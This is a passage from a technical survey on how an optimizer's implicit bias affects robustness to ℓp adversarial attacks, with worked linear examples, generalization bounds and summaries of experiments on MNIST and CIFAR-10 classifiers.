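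The argument rests on a difference between two objectives. Adversarial training minimizes an average loss, which can be lower when one example is misclassified and the rest get higher scores. Suppose one classifier gives each of 100 attacked training examples a correct-class score of 0.1, so all of them are right. Its total logistic loss is 64. A second classifier gives one example a score of −5 and the other 99 a score of 5. It gets one example wrong, but its total loss is only 5.7. By definition, the maximally robust classifier must label every training example correctly, which rules out the second classifier.

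This definition protects accuracy on the training set. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints ensure perfect accuracy only near the training examples, and that going further requires assumptions about how the data arise. The definition also requires separable data. If no classifier fits every example, one has to allow some errors, and they note that this brings the trade-off back.

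### A matched optimizer that loses accuracy

A constructed example shows how much accuracy can drop. Each input has 101 coordinates. Inputs with label +1 have mean μ = (3, 1, …, 1), with 100 ones, and inputs with label −1 have mean −μ. Every coordinate has independent normal noise with standard deviation 3.

We can train a classifier with each optimizer on just two points, the noiseless means μ and −μ. This is unrealistic, but it removes sampling noise, so the classifiers differ only because of their norms. As in the earlier two-point example, coordinate descent reaches weights proportional to (1, 0, …, 0), gradient descent reaches (3, 1, …, 1) and sign descent reaches (1, 1, …, 1).

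For a new input, the correct-class score is w·μ plus normal noise with standard deviation 3‖w‖₂. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. The robust accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{3\,\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard accuracy. For gradient descent, w·μ = 9 + 100 = 109, ‖w‖₂ = √109 ≈ 10.44 and ‖w‖₁ = 103. Its standard accuracy is Φ(109/31.3) = Φ(3.48), or about 99.97%. At ε = 1 the attack leaves only Φ(6/31.3) = Φ(0.19), or 57.6%. The same steps give the other rows:

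| | w·μ | ‖w‖₂ | ‖w‖₁ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate descent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 79.8% | **74.8%** |
| Gradient descent | 109 | 10.44 | 103 | **99.97%** | **96.7%** | 57.6% |
| Sign descent | 103 | 10.05 | 101 | **99.97%** | 95.9% | 52.6% |

Coordinate descent, the matched optimizer for ℓ∞ attacks, is 17 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent at ε = 1. But it mislabels about one in six unperturbed inputs, while the other two optimizers mislabel about three in ten thousand.

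Under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.5, coordinate descent has robust accuracy 17 points lower than gradient descent, even though it is the optimizer matched to that attack. Its decision boundary is farther from the training points, at an ℓ∞ distance of 3 compared with 1.06 for gradient descent. Coordinate descent has the higher robust accuracy only when ε exceeds about 0.84.

The reason is that the label can be predicted either from the first coordinate or from many of the others combined. The first coordinate alone is right 84% of the time. Any one of the others is right only 63% of the time, but a hundred of them together are right 99.96% of the time, because their noise largely averages out. An attacker with ε = 1 can shift all hundred of those means to zero, leaving only noise, but the first coordinate still has a mean of 2 and so still helps predict the label.

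For this kind of data, the best linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack has each weight proportional to the corresponding mean minus ε, or zero if that difference is negative. Setting ε = 0 gives the gradient descent weights, and setting ε = 1 gives the coordinate descent weights. No linear classifier is best at both values of ε, so changing the optimizer cannot remove the trade-off.

*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) splits robust error into standard error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly until someone attacks them. This split makes such trade-offs easy to see. At ε = 1, coordinate descent has a standard error of 15.9% and a boundary error of 9.4%, while gradient descent has almost no standard error but a boundary error of 42.4%.

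On the same data, matching the optimizer to an ℓ1 attack lowers standard accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. Such an attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖∞, and the matched optimizer is sign descent. At an ℓ1 attack size of 20, robust accuracy is 99.7% for sign descent, 94.1% for gradient descent, and nearly 0% for coordinate descent.

### What the weight norm does to the generalization gap

Real training sets contain noise that a classifier can fit, and this problem is worse under attack. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, mention an adversarially trained network with about 96% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on test images. They also recount a result of Schmidt and colleagues on separating two spherical normal distributions in d dimensions. A fixed number of examples is enough for good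 standard accuracy, but good accuracy under ℓ∞ attack requires a number proportional to √d.

To bound the gap between training and test performance, Yin and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Give each of the n training examples a random sign σᵢ, equally likely to be +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class F whose scores agree best with those signs, and average over all the ways the signs could fall:

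$$\mathfrak R(F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

If a class can fit random labels well, success on the true training labels is weak evidence about new data. For attacked inputs, the definition uses the worst-case correct-class score of each example, and we can write the result as $\tilde{\mathfrak R}$. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every classifier in the class then satisfies

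$$\text{robust test error}\;\le\;\text{robust training loss}+\frac2\rho\,\tilde{\mathfrak R}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The training loss here is 1 for an attacked example with a negative score, 0 for one with a score of at least ρ, and falls linearly in between.

Now consider all linear classifiers with ‖w‖ᵣ ≤ W. Without an attack, the best agreement with the random signs is W times the dual norm of the average of the σᵢxᵢ. This depends on the data but contains no explicit factor of d. An attack measured in ℓp lowers every score by the same amount, ε‖w‖q, where ℓq is the dual norm, and so adds

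$$-\,\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q\,\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i$$

to the quantity that the class is trying to make large. If more of the signs are negative than positive, this term is positive, and the class gains by choosing weights with a large ‖w‖q. The sum of the signs is typically about √n in size. The largest ‖w‖q possible when ‖w‖ᵣ ≤ W is W·max(d^(1/q − 1/r), 1). Combining these, and allowing for the half of all draws in which the term is no use, gives

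$$\tilde{\mathfrak R}\;\le\;\mathfrak R+\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\!\big(d^{\,1/q-1/r},\,1\big).$$

Yin and colleagues proved a bound of this form for ℓ∞ attacks. In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) extended it to every ℓp attack. They also proved that $\tilde{\mathfrak R}$ is at least as large as $\mathfrak R$ and at least 1/√2 times the added term, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on d. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) call this the best-known result for linear classifiers.

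The factor max(d^(1/q − 1/r), 1) takes these values:

| Norm limited by W | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | √d | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | d | √d | 1 |

Limiting the dual of the attack norm, ℓq, always avoids this dimension penalty, but so does limiting any ℓr norm with r below q. An ℓ1 limit therefore avoids it under all three attacks. Under ℓ1 attacks, q is infinite, so every choice of r avoids it. Awasthi and colleagues recommend penalizing an ℓr norm with r between 1 and q.

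Yin and colleagues tested the ℓ∞ case by adversarially training linear classifiers on random sets of 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs per setting. A stronger ℓ1 penalty narrowed the gap between robust performance on training data and on test data. The same happened in a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. These results support the theory, but Yin and colleagues plotted only the gap, and a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean higher robust accuracy. A very strong penalty closes the gap by making the classifier equally bad on both sets.

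They also varied the dimension by shrinking the images to 196 pixels or expanding them to 3,136, while keeping each image's Euclidean length fixed. The gap grew with the number of pixels. To keep the length fixed, the expanded images replaced each original pixel with four of half the brightness, so an attack with the same ε was twice as large relative to the pixel values. Extra dimensions therefore help an ℓ∞ attacker by weakening the signal in each coordinate without reducing the permitted change to it.

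A similar penalty appears in networks. Yin and colleagues considered ReLU networks in which the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most s. Under ℓ∞ attack, the complexity of this class is at least a constant times sε√(d/n). Muon favours small spectral norms, so its bias doesn't remove the √d penalty. For networks with one hidden layer, limiting the sum of the absolute first-layer weights removes the penalty from a bound on a related loss, which is never smaller than the adversarial loss. High complexity means that this method cannot guarantee good performance without more data, but a particular trained network may still perform well.

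### Four combinations of sparse and dense

The table of penalties compares classes with the same limit W, but fitting the data may require a much larger W in one norm than in another. For any weight vector, ‖w‖₁ lies between ‖w‖₂ and √d‖w‖₂. If the true rule uses all the coordinates about equally, an ℓ1 limit has to be √d times looser than an ℓ2 limit to allow it, which cancels the advantage ℓ1 seems to have throughout the table.

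Tsilivis and colleagues worked out the consequences in *The Price of Implicit Bias*. They assume that some true weight vector w\* labels every input correctly even under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε. We can scale w\* so that every attacked input has a correct-class score of at least 1. The robust test error of the classifier with the largest margin after the attack is then at most on the order of

$$\frac{\|w^*\|_1\big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon\big)}{\sqrt n}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{\|w^*\|_2\big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\big)}{\sqrt n},$$

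depending on whether the weight norm in the margin is ℓ1 or ℓ2. Both bounds also have the same small term for the chance of an unlucky sample.

The ℓ1 bound applies to ordinary coordinate descent as well as to adversarial training. An ℓ∞ attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖₁, so it lowers every classifier's ℓ1-normalized margin by ε, and the same classifier still has the largest margin. If the margin is normalized by the ℓ2 norm instead, the attack can change which classifier is best.

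Call a vector dense if all its d entries are of order 1, and sparse if only k of them are non-zero. A dense vector has an ℓ1 norm of order d and an ℓ2 norm of order √d. For a sparse vector, these are k and √k. Substituting them, and leaving out constants and the common factor 1/√n, gives four cases:

| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 bound | ℓ2 bound | Smaller bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | Dense | k√log d + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) | ℓ1 |
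| Sparse | Sparse | k√log d + εk | k + ε√(kd) | ℓ1, unless ε is tiny |
| Dense | Dense | d√log d + εd | d + εd | about equal |
| Dense | Sparse | d√log d + εd | √(kd) + εd | ℓ2 |

(Rescaling w\* multiplies both bounds by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

**Sparse weights, dense inputs.** Here ℓ1, the norm matched to an ℓ∞ attack, gives better accuracy than ℓ2 with or without the attack. The ℓ2 classifier is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it puts some weight on nearly every coordinate, including the many unrelated to the label. Those weights add noise to ordinary predictions and give an ℓ∞ attacker more coordinates to exploit.

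**Sparse weights, sparse inputs.** Without an attack, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 classifiers should be about equally accurate. The ℓ2 classifier's stray weights do little harm because most coordinates of a new input are zero. But an ℓ∞ attacker can change those zeros, which makes the stray weights harmful. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, the part of the bound due to the attack is about 32 times larger for ℓ2 than for ℓ1. This is the clearest case of a weakness that testing on unperturbed inputs would miss.

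When both the weights and the inputs are dense, the ℓ2 bound is smaller than the ℓ1 bound by a factor of √log d at ε = 0, and this advantage shrinks as ε grows. In simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues, coordinate descent did better than the bounds suggest, so the bounds may understate how well ℓ1 does here.

**Dense weights and sparse inputs** favour ℓ2 even under ℓ∞ attack. Suppose each input records which words occur in a short document, and thousands of words each carry a little information about the topic. A classifier that uses only a few of those words has no evidence about the topic when a document contains none of them. Spreading the weights avoids this problem. Because the true weights are dense, the part of the bound due to the attack is of the same order for both norms.

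Assuming that the true rule is robust also requires ε to be very small in this last case. An input with k non-zero entries can have a score of order k at most, while the attack lowers the score by ε‖w\*‖₁, which is of order εd. The true rule can be robust only if ε is at most of order k/d, or about 0.001 when d = 10,000 and k = 10. An attack this small adds little to the ℓ2 bound. Larger ℓ∞ attacks would make even the true rule fail, so choosing a different norm wouldn't help.

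In all four cases, the part of the upper bound due to the attack is never smaller for ℓ2, because ‖w\*‖₁ ≤ √d‖w\*‖₂. When ℓ2 has the smaller bound under ℓ∞ attack, it's because ℓ2 learns the unperturbed problem from fewer examples. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error, though.

Vilucchio and colleagues avoid that weakness by calculating the errors exactly for one family of problems. They study adversarial training with a penalty on a chosen weight norm. The inputs are normally distributed, a hidden linear rule determines the labels, possibly with noise, and n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. The standard error depends on the angle between the learned and true weights. The boundary error depends on both that angle and the ratio ‖w‖q/‖w‖₂, which determines how far an attack can move a score relative to the scores' natural variation.

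They find that penalizing the dual of the attack norm can substantially improve both robustness and accuracy over other penalties. When data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as attacks get larger. The exact results apply only to this simple setting but, like the bounds, they indicate that a matched norm need not reduce standard accuracy.

### What to know before choosing a norm

Choosing a weight norm requires knowing both the attack norm and the likely size of the attack relative to the signal in each coordinate. In the example with 101 coordinates, the best weights for unperturbed data are dense, but an attack with ε = 1 removes the signal from a hundred coordinates, and the best weights become sparse. Choosing a norm based only on which pixels are informative in unperturbed images would lead to the wrong choice for that attack.

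Sparsity also matters, both in the inputs, where it is easy to check, and in the true weights, where it usually isn't. For some medical tests, we may know from the subject that only a few measurements matter, but for photographs there is seldom a good reason to expect a few pixels to determine the label. The number of examples matters too, because all the bounds shrink as 1/√n. With plenty of data, a poor choice of norm does less harm, although it can still matter if the optimizer relies on a few extreme examples.

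For a linear classifier, the distance formula gives the exact robust accuracy on held-out images at every ε, without running an attack. One can therefore train with several norms, plot standard and robust accuracy for each, and see where the curves cross. If the attack size is uncertain, the crossing point matters more than the result at any single ε. In the 101-coordinate example, coordinate descent makes sense only if one expects ℓ∞ attacks larger than 0.84 and can accept 84% accuracy without an attack.

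## Matching the optimizer to the attack in adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack into the loss. For linear models, this makes the choice of optimizer matter less only when the attack is large. When the attack is smaller, many classifiers resist it on every training example, and the optimizer's norm still determines which one training reaches.

### What the worst-case loss leaves open

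Since an ℓp attack of size ε lowers every correct-class score by ε‖w‖q, with ℓq the dual norm, the exponential loss of a linear classifier on the worst perturbations is

$$\tilde L(w)=\sum_i\exp\!\big(-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_q\big).$$

At ε = 0 this is ordinary training, the case in which Faghri and colleagues matched optimizers to attacks. Let ε\* be the largest ℓp distance that any linear classifier can keep from all the training points while labelling them correctly. If ε is below ε\*, some classifiers label every training point correctly with a boundary more than ε away from all of them. These classifiers also label every attacked example correctly, and scaling up the weights of any one of them brings the loss towards zero. The loss therefore has no minimizer that would single out one of them.

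Above ε\*, no such classifier exists. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) state in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that the worst-case loss then has a single finite minimizer, which also minimizes the ordinary loss plus some ℓq penalty. Every optimizer that converges to the minimum reaches the same classifier, so the optimizer's norm can affect the final result only when ε is no larger than ε\*.

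### Steepest descent on the worst-case loss

In *The Price of Implicit Bias*, Tsilivis and colleagues analysed steepest descent on this loss, with steps measured in any ℓr norm. Their Theorem 4.3 covers infinitesimal steps from any starting weights. For ε below ε\*, it gives

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\min_i y_i\,w_t\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w_t\|_q}{\|w_t\|_r}\;=\;\max_{w\ne0}\frac{\min_i y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_q}{\|w\|_r}\;=:\;\gamma_\varepsilon .$$

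The numerator is the smallest score after the attack, and the denominator is the weight norm belonging to the optimizer. In other words, training approaches the classifier with the smallest ‖w‖r among those that give every attacked training example a score of at least 1. (The published statement also allows ε = ε\*, but the proof needs the loss to tend to zero, which it cannot do there.)

The proof follows the one for ordinary training, with one extra step. Write rᵢ for the loss on attacked example i. The negative gradient of the loss is now the sum of rᵢ(yᵢxᵢ − εs), where s is a gradient of ‖w‖q, or a subgradient where the norm has a kink. Such an s has an ℓp norm of at most 1, so s·u ≤ ‖u‖q for every u. If u is a vector with ‖u‖r = 1 that attains γε, then

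$$-g\cdot u\;\ge\;\sum_i r_i\big(y_i\,u\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|u\|_q\big)\;\ge\;\gamma_\varepsilon\,\tilde L .$$

Steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast as a step along u would. So, as before, log(1/L̃) grows by at least γε for each unit of distance the weights travel, while their norm grows by at most one unit.

The theorem assumes that a path with infinitesimal steps exists. In the NeurIPS 2024 version, Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for 1 < r < ∞, which excludes coordinate descent and sign descent. Their proof also relies on the gradient changing continuously, but under ℓ∞ attacks the gradient jumps whenever a weight crosses zero. These gaps are probably technical, since real training takes finite steps.

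Li and colleagues had already proved the gradient descent case, r = 2, with finite steps. They called the limit a "robust SVM", the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin from the balls of radius ε, in the attack norm, around the training points.

### Adding the two norms

Li and colleagues also noticed that the attack can move from the constraints into the norm. Tsilivis and colleagues extended this to other optimizers. The limit solves

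$$\min_w\;\|w\|_r+\lambda\|w\|_q\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

for some λ > 0 that depends on ε and the data. Adversarial training therefore acts like ordinary training with a combined norm, made up of the optimizer's own norm and the dual of the attack norm.

A short calculation gives the value of λ. By the definition of γε, every w satisfies

$$\min_i y_i\,w\cdot x_i\;\le\;\gamma_\varepsilon\|w\|_r+\varepsilon\|w\|_q ,$$

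with equality for the classifier that training approaches. That classifier therefore has the largest possible margin relative to the norm on the right. Dividing this norm by γε gives λ = ε/γε. As ε grows, γε shrinks, because a stronger attack lowers every score. So λ rises from zero without an attack to infinity as ε approaches ε\*.

The two training points used earlier are (3, 1) with label +1 and (−3, −1) with label −1. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers both coordinates of the first point by ε, which leaves (3 − ε, 1 − ε). While ε is below 1, the second coordinate still has some signal, and the limiting weights are proportional to (3 − ε, 1 − ε) under gradient descent and equal under sign descent. Once ε exceeds 1, a non-zero second weight only helps the attacker, and every optimizer drops it. The table gives the ℓ∞ distance from the training points to the boundary and the λ for gradient descent.

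| Attack size ε in training | λ (gradient descent) | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 3 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 3 | 2.91 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.9 | 29 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Here ε\* is 3, but the three optimizers already agree once ε passes 1.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a general result about this agreement. At ε = ε\*, any classifier that withstands the attack on the training set has a smallest attacked score of zero. Dividing by any weight norm therefore gives an attacked margin of zero, which is the best possible at that ε. If there is only one such classifier, every optimizer approaches it as ε approaches ε\*. If there are several, which can happen under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, its norm can still determine which one the optimizer ends up near when ε is just below ε\*.

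### When the unmatched optimizer does better

With a matched optimizer, ‖w‖r and ‖w‖q are the same norm, so λ has no effect. Coordinate descent approaches the same classifier under ℓ∞ attacks of every size up to ε\*, as its column in the table shows. With an unmatched optimizer, the classifier adapts to the size of the attack, which can be an advantage.

In the earlier example with 101 coordinates, the class means are (3, 1, …, 1) and its negative, and training uses only those two points. With adversarial training at ε = 0.9, gradient descent reaches weights proportional to (2.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), which give the best linear classifier for that attack.

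| | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate descent, with or without adversarial training | 84.1% | 75.8% |
| Gradient descent, ordinary training | 99.97% | 69.9% |
| Gradient descent, adversarial training | 99.0% | 78.1% |

Gradient descent with adversarial training beats the matched optimizer on both measures. The example favors gradient descent, though, because training on noiseless points keeps it from developing the stray weights that an ℓ∞ attacker could exploit.

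### Reaching the limit sooner

Under ℓ2 attacks, gradient descent is the matched optimizer, so adversarial training doesn't change the direction the weights converge to. Li and colleagues proved that it can speed up convergence, with the error in the weights' direction shrinking roughly as 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. At the faster rate, halving the error takes about four times as many steps.

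The speed-up comes from the length of the weight vector w. Suppose the best ℓ2 margin is 1. To give every training example a score of at least 10, w needs a length of at least 10. An attack of size 0.9 leaves only 0.1 of the margin, so keeping every score at 10 or above under attack requires a length of at least 100. Li and colleagues showed that the part of w that points away from the best direction stays bounded if the examples nearest the boundary span the input space. That part therefore makes up a smaller share of w as w grows.

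In a test on four points in two dimensions, with ε set to 95% of the best margin, the direction and the ordinary training loss both converged much faster with adversarial training than without it. When Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish 2s from 9s in MNIST, adversarial training again lowered the loss on unperturbed training images faster, most clearly in the narrowest networks.

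The guarantee requires an ε that approaches the best margin at a rate set by the planned number of steps. That margin is seldom known before training, and if ε exceeds it, the problem has a finite minimizer instead. For attacks in other norms, the rate that Li and colleagues proved is still only 1/log t.

### Diagonal networks under attack

Under ordinary training, gradient descent on a diagonal network favours a small ℓ1 norm. To find out whether it still does under attack, Tsilivis and colleagues studied the form w = u² − v², entry by entry. They relied on a theorem that Lyu and Zhu published in 2022 about gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on homogeneous networks. If the worst-case loss tends to zero and the worst perturbation stays the same when all the parameters grow by a common factor, the parameters approach the direction of a KKT point of

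$$\min_{u,v}\;\tfrac12\big(\|u\|_2^2+\|v\|_2^2\big)\quad\text{subject to every attacked score being at least 1.}$$

The diagonal network meets the condition on perturbations because the worst ℓ∞ perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights in w. Tsilivis and colleagues showed that this problem has the same optimal value as minimizing ‖w‖₁ under the same constraints. Its best solution is therefore the one that coordinate descent applied directly to w would approach.

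However, a KKT point need not be the best solution. In the two-point example, a network can have zero weight on the first coordinate and positive weight on the second. The gradient with respect to each factor of the first weight is proportional to that factor, so it is also zero, and the first-order conditions hold. This classifier has an ℓ∞ distance of only 1, compared with 3 for the best one. Tsilivis and colleagues expect that extending a 2020 analysis of diagonal networks under ordinary training can prove convergence to the best solution, but they do not give a proof.

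### Simulations with linear models

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data with 512 dimensions and between 64 and 1,024 training points. They labelled the points with a random linear rule and varied how many of the rule's weights and how many input coordinates were non-zero. They compared coordinate descent, gradient descent and gradient descent on a diagonal network, each with and without ℓ∞ attacks during training.

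For each dataset, they ran coordinate descent without an attack for 100,000 steps to estimate ε\*, then set ε to a fraction of that estimate. To compare the optimizers fairly, they stopped each one when its training loss reached 10⁻³, or after 200,000 steps. They started the diagonal network from very small parameters, about 0.00003 each, to bring out its ℓ1 bias early. Because the classifiers were linear, they could calculate exact robust accuracy on 262,144 new points.

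With dense weights and dense inputs, the three methods had similar gaps between training and test accuracy when there was no attack. When ε was half of ε\* and training data were scarce, gradient descent's gap in robust accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger than those of the other two methods. All three methods reached 100% robust accuracy on these training sets, so gradient descent's robust test accuracy was lower by the same amount.

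When the true rule had only about four non-zero weights, coordinate descent and the diagonal network were already ahead without an attack, and their lead grew under one. Gradient descent did as well as coordinate descent under attack when the weights were dense and the inputs very sparse. Averaged over the training-set sizes, the advantage of coordinate descent grew as ε rose from zero to a quarter of ε\*. The theory of the large-attack limit predicts that the two methods will perform alike beyond some larger ε.

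Smaller datasets are easier to separate with a wide margin, so their ε\* is larger and Tsilivis and colleagues attacked them more strongly. The 20-point gap on small datasets therefore reflects both scarce data and a larger attack.

The true rule isn't robust on new points either, because normally distributed inputs can fall arbitrarily close to its boundary. With dense weights in 512 dimensions, an attack of size ε lowers the rule's scores by about 18ε standard deviations, so an attack of size 0.05 makes it misclassify about 63% of inputs. The simulations are good evidence about which optimizer does better, but no model could solve their task robustly.

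Better robustness sometimes came with lower standard accuracy. With dense weights and inputs and ε at half of ε\*, gradient descent had the smaller gap on unperturbed points but the larger gap under attack. Tsilivis and colleagues found no such trade-off when the true weights were sparse and the inputs dense.

### Sign descent on a small ReLU network

No exact formula gives the worst perturbation for a neural network, so Tsilivis and colleagues could study networks only through experiments. They compared gradient descent with sign descent, which they found easier to use than other steepest descent methods. They had trouble running adversarial training with coordinate descent at large ε even on linear models, so their network experiments don't include it, although it is the optimizer matched to ℓ∞ attacks.

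Their first network had one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms, which makes it homogeneous. They trained it to distinguish 2s from 7s on 250 MNIST images, using the exponential loss and computing every gradient on the full training set. They divided the initial weights by 100 so that the network would approach a large margin sooner. For adversarial training, they limited perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of ε = 0.2 and approximated the worst one with ten steps of projected gradient descent.

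Without an attack, the two optimizers had almost the same test accuracy. With the attack, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent's robust accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher on test images, averaged over three random seeds. In runs on 100 images with ε at 0.2 and 0.3, the optimizers also differed more under attack than without one.

Sign descent also avoided robust overfitting, a common problem in which robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training while robust training accuracy keeps rising. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that implicit bias may be part of the cause. The margin theorems describe late training, so an optimizer might first find a classifier that does well on new images and then move towards a worse one as its norm increasingly determines the solution. This would fit the late drop in test accuracy, but they call the explanation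 only plausible and leave it for future work. One could test it by tracking the relevant margins during training and checking whether robust test accuracy starts to fall as the classifier nears the limit the theorems predict.

The linear theory would not have predicted that sign descent would perform best, because it pairs sign descent with ℓ1 attacks. The earlier bounds for networks with one hidden layer give the same pairing.

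In an appendix, Tsilivis and colleagues explain why they expected the two optimizers to produce different networks. Margins in different norms favour different solutions, and they expected Lyu and Li's margin result for gradient descent on homogeneous networks to have a counterpart for steepest descent in other norms and, by what they call a "leap of faith", for adversarial training too.

Part of this reasoning has now been proved. *Flavors of Margin* covers sign descent under ordinary training, and Lyu and Zhu's theorem covers gradient descent under adversarial training. (Frank, Srebro and colleagues cite *Flavors of Margin* as follow-up work in their slides for the talk *The Price of Implicit Bias in Robust ML*.) Neither result covers sign descent under adversarial training, but there is good reason to expect a similar one. If the attack finds the worst perturbation, multiplying all the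 parameters by c multiplies the score of an attacked example by the same power of c as an ordinary score. The argument that the margin never falls relies mainly on this property. But ten steps of projected gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation, so the argument would apply only approximately to these experiments.

Even a full proof would establish only which parameter norm each optimizer favours, not why a small ℓ∞ norm of the parameters helped against ℓ∞ attacks on these images.

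The norm may not fully explain the 4.11 points either. Both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.00001, but gradient descent's steps shrink as the loss falls and sign descent's do not, so sign descent may have moved much further towards its limit after the same number of passes through the data. The experiment also used only three seeds, and ten attack steps can overestimate robust accuracy. It shows that the optimizer can matter in adversarial training even when both networks fit the training set perfectly, but it doesn't support a rule for matching optimizers to attacks in networks.

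### A reversal on convolutional networks

In the second network experiment, gradient descent beat sign descent. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on all ten MNIST digits, using 100, 250 or 10,000 images and an ε of 0, 0.3 or 0.4. Gradient descent's advantage tended to be larger with fewer images and stronger attacks. One exception was a noticeable gap with 10,000 images and no attack, which they attribute to sign descent becoming unstable near the end of training.

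They point out that a change of parameterization can reverse an optimizer's effect, as it does for diagonal networks. That may explain the result here, but much else changed too. The convolutional network has bias terms, so it isn't homogeneous and the margin theorems don't apply. It started from PyTorch's default weights instead of very small ones, and it used the cross-entropy loss. They used a learning rate of 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for sign descent, which diverged at the larger values they tried.

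Tsilivis and colleagues also compared the networks as soon as the training loss reached 10⁻³, or 10⁻¹ in the hardest settings. At that point a network may still be far from the solution its optimizer approaches in the limit, and its starting weights and learning rate could matter as much as the norm. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training both kinds of network on the same digits with the same loss, starting scale and stopping rule.

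## Deep networks under ordinary training: SGD against Adam, RMSProp and Muon

Most networks train on ordinary images or text, without adversarial examples. If the optimizer affected their robustness, people could make them more robust by changing a line of code. Most studies compare stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches, with adaptive methods such as Adam, which divide each weight's step by a measure of its past gradients. RMSProp is similar to Adam but uses the current gradient in the numerator instead of an average, and Adagrad adds up all the past squared gradients instead of averaging recent ones.

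### Five optimizers on two datasets

*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) tests a small convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. For each of five optimizers, Khoury searched over learning rates, kept the setting that gave the most robust model on 5,000 held-out images, and trained a new model with it for the final test. Khoury counted an image as misclassified if any of several attacks succeeded, including one that needs no gradients.

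No particular attack size suits a model that trained without attacks. Khoury therefore averaged robust accuracy over all sizes up to a maximum:

$$\mathrm{NAUC}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\mathrm{acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

This normalized area under the curve runs from 0 to 1. A model would score about 0.05 if it had 95% standard accuracy and its robust accuracy fell linearly to zero at a tenth of the maximum attack size. The models trained without attacks scored as follows.

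| | MNIST, ℓ∞ | MNIST, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 0.22 | **0.49** | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 | **0.06** | 0.15 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Adagrad | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | **0.19** |
| RMSProp | **0.33** | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Neither family is consistently more robust. Under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum ranks first and SGD without it ranks last, although in the margin theory momentum doesn't change which solution gradient descent approaches. All these scores are so low that the ranking may mean little. The clearest difference is on MNIST, where RMSProp kept 22% accuracy at an ℓ∞ attack size of 0.2 and Adam, in second place, kept 7%. The linear theory gives no reason to expect this, because it associates sign-like methods with robustness to ℓ1 attacks.

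Khoury nevertheless concludes that non-adaptive methods consistently produce more robust models. The support comes mainly from a second set of models, trained adversarially. SGD, with or without momentum, had or tied for the highest score in all four comparisons. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, the scores ranged from 0.26 for SGD with momentum to 0.22 for Adagrad and RMSProp. On MNIST under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3, SGD kept 91.5% accuracy and Adagrad 83.5%. Adversarial training took about ten times as long, so Khoury tried fewer settings for these models.

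On MNIST, adversarial training also narrowed the gap between the best and worst optimizers' ℓ∞ scores from 0.11 to 0.05. Khoury offers a partial explanation from linear regression with the squared loss, where an ℓ2 attack of size ε turns each error |w·x − y| into |w·x − y| + ε‖w‖₂. The resulting loss is convex and, for all but one value of ε, has a single minimum, so every optimizer that reaches the minimum finds the same model, but this isn't guaranteed for deep networks.

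### The 2017 warning about adaptive methods

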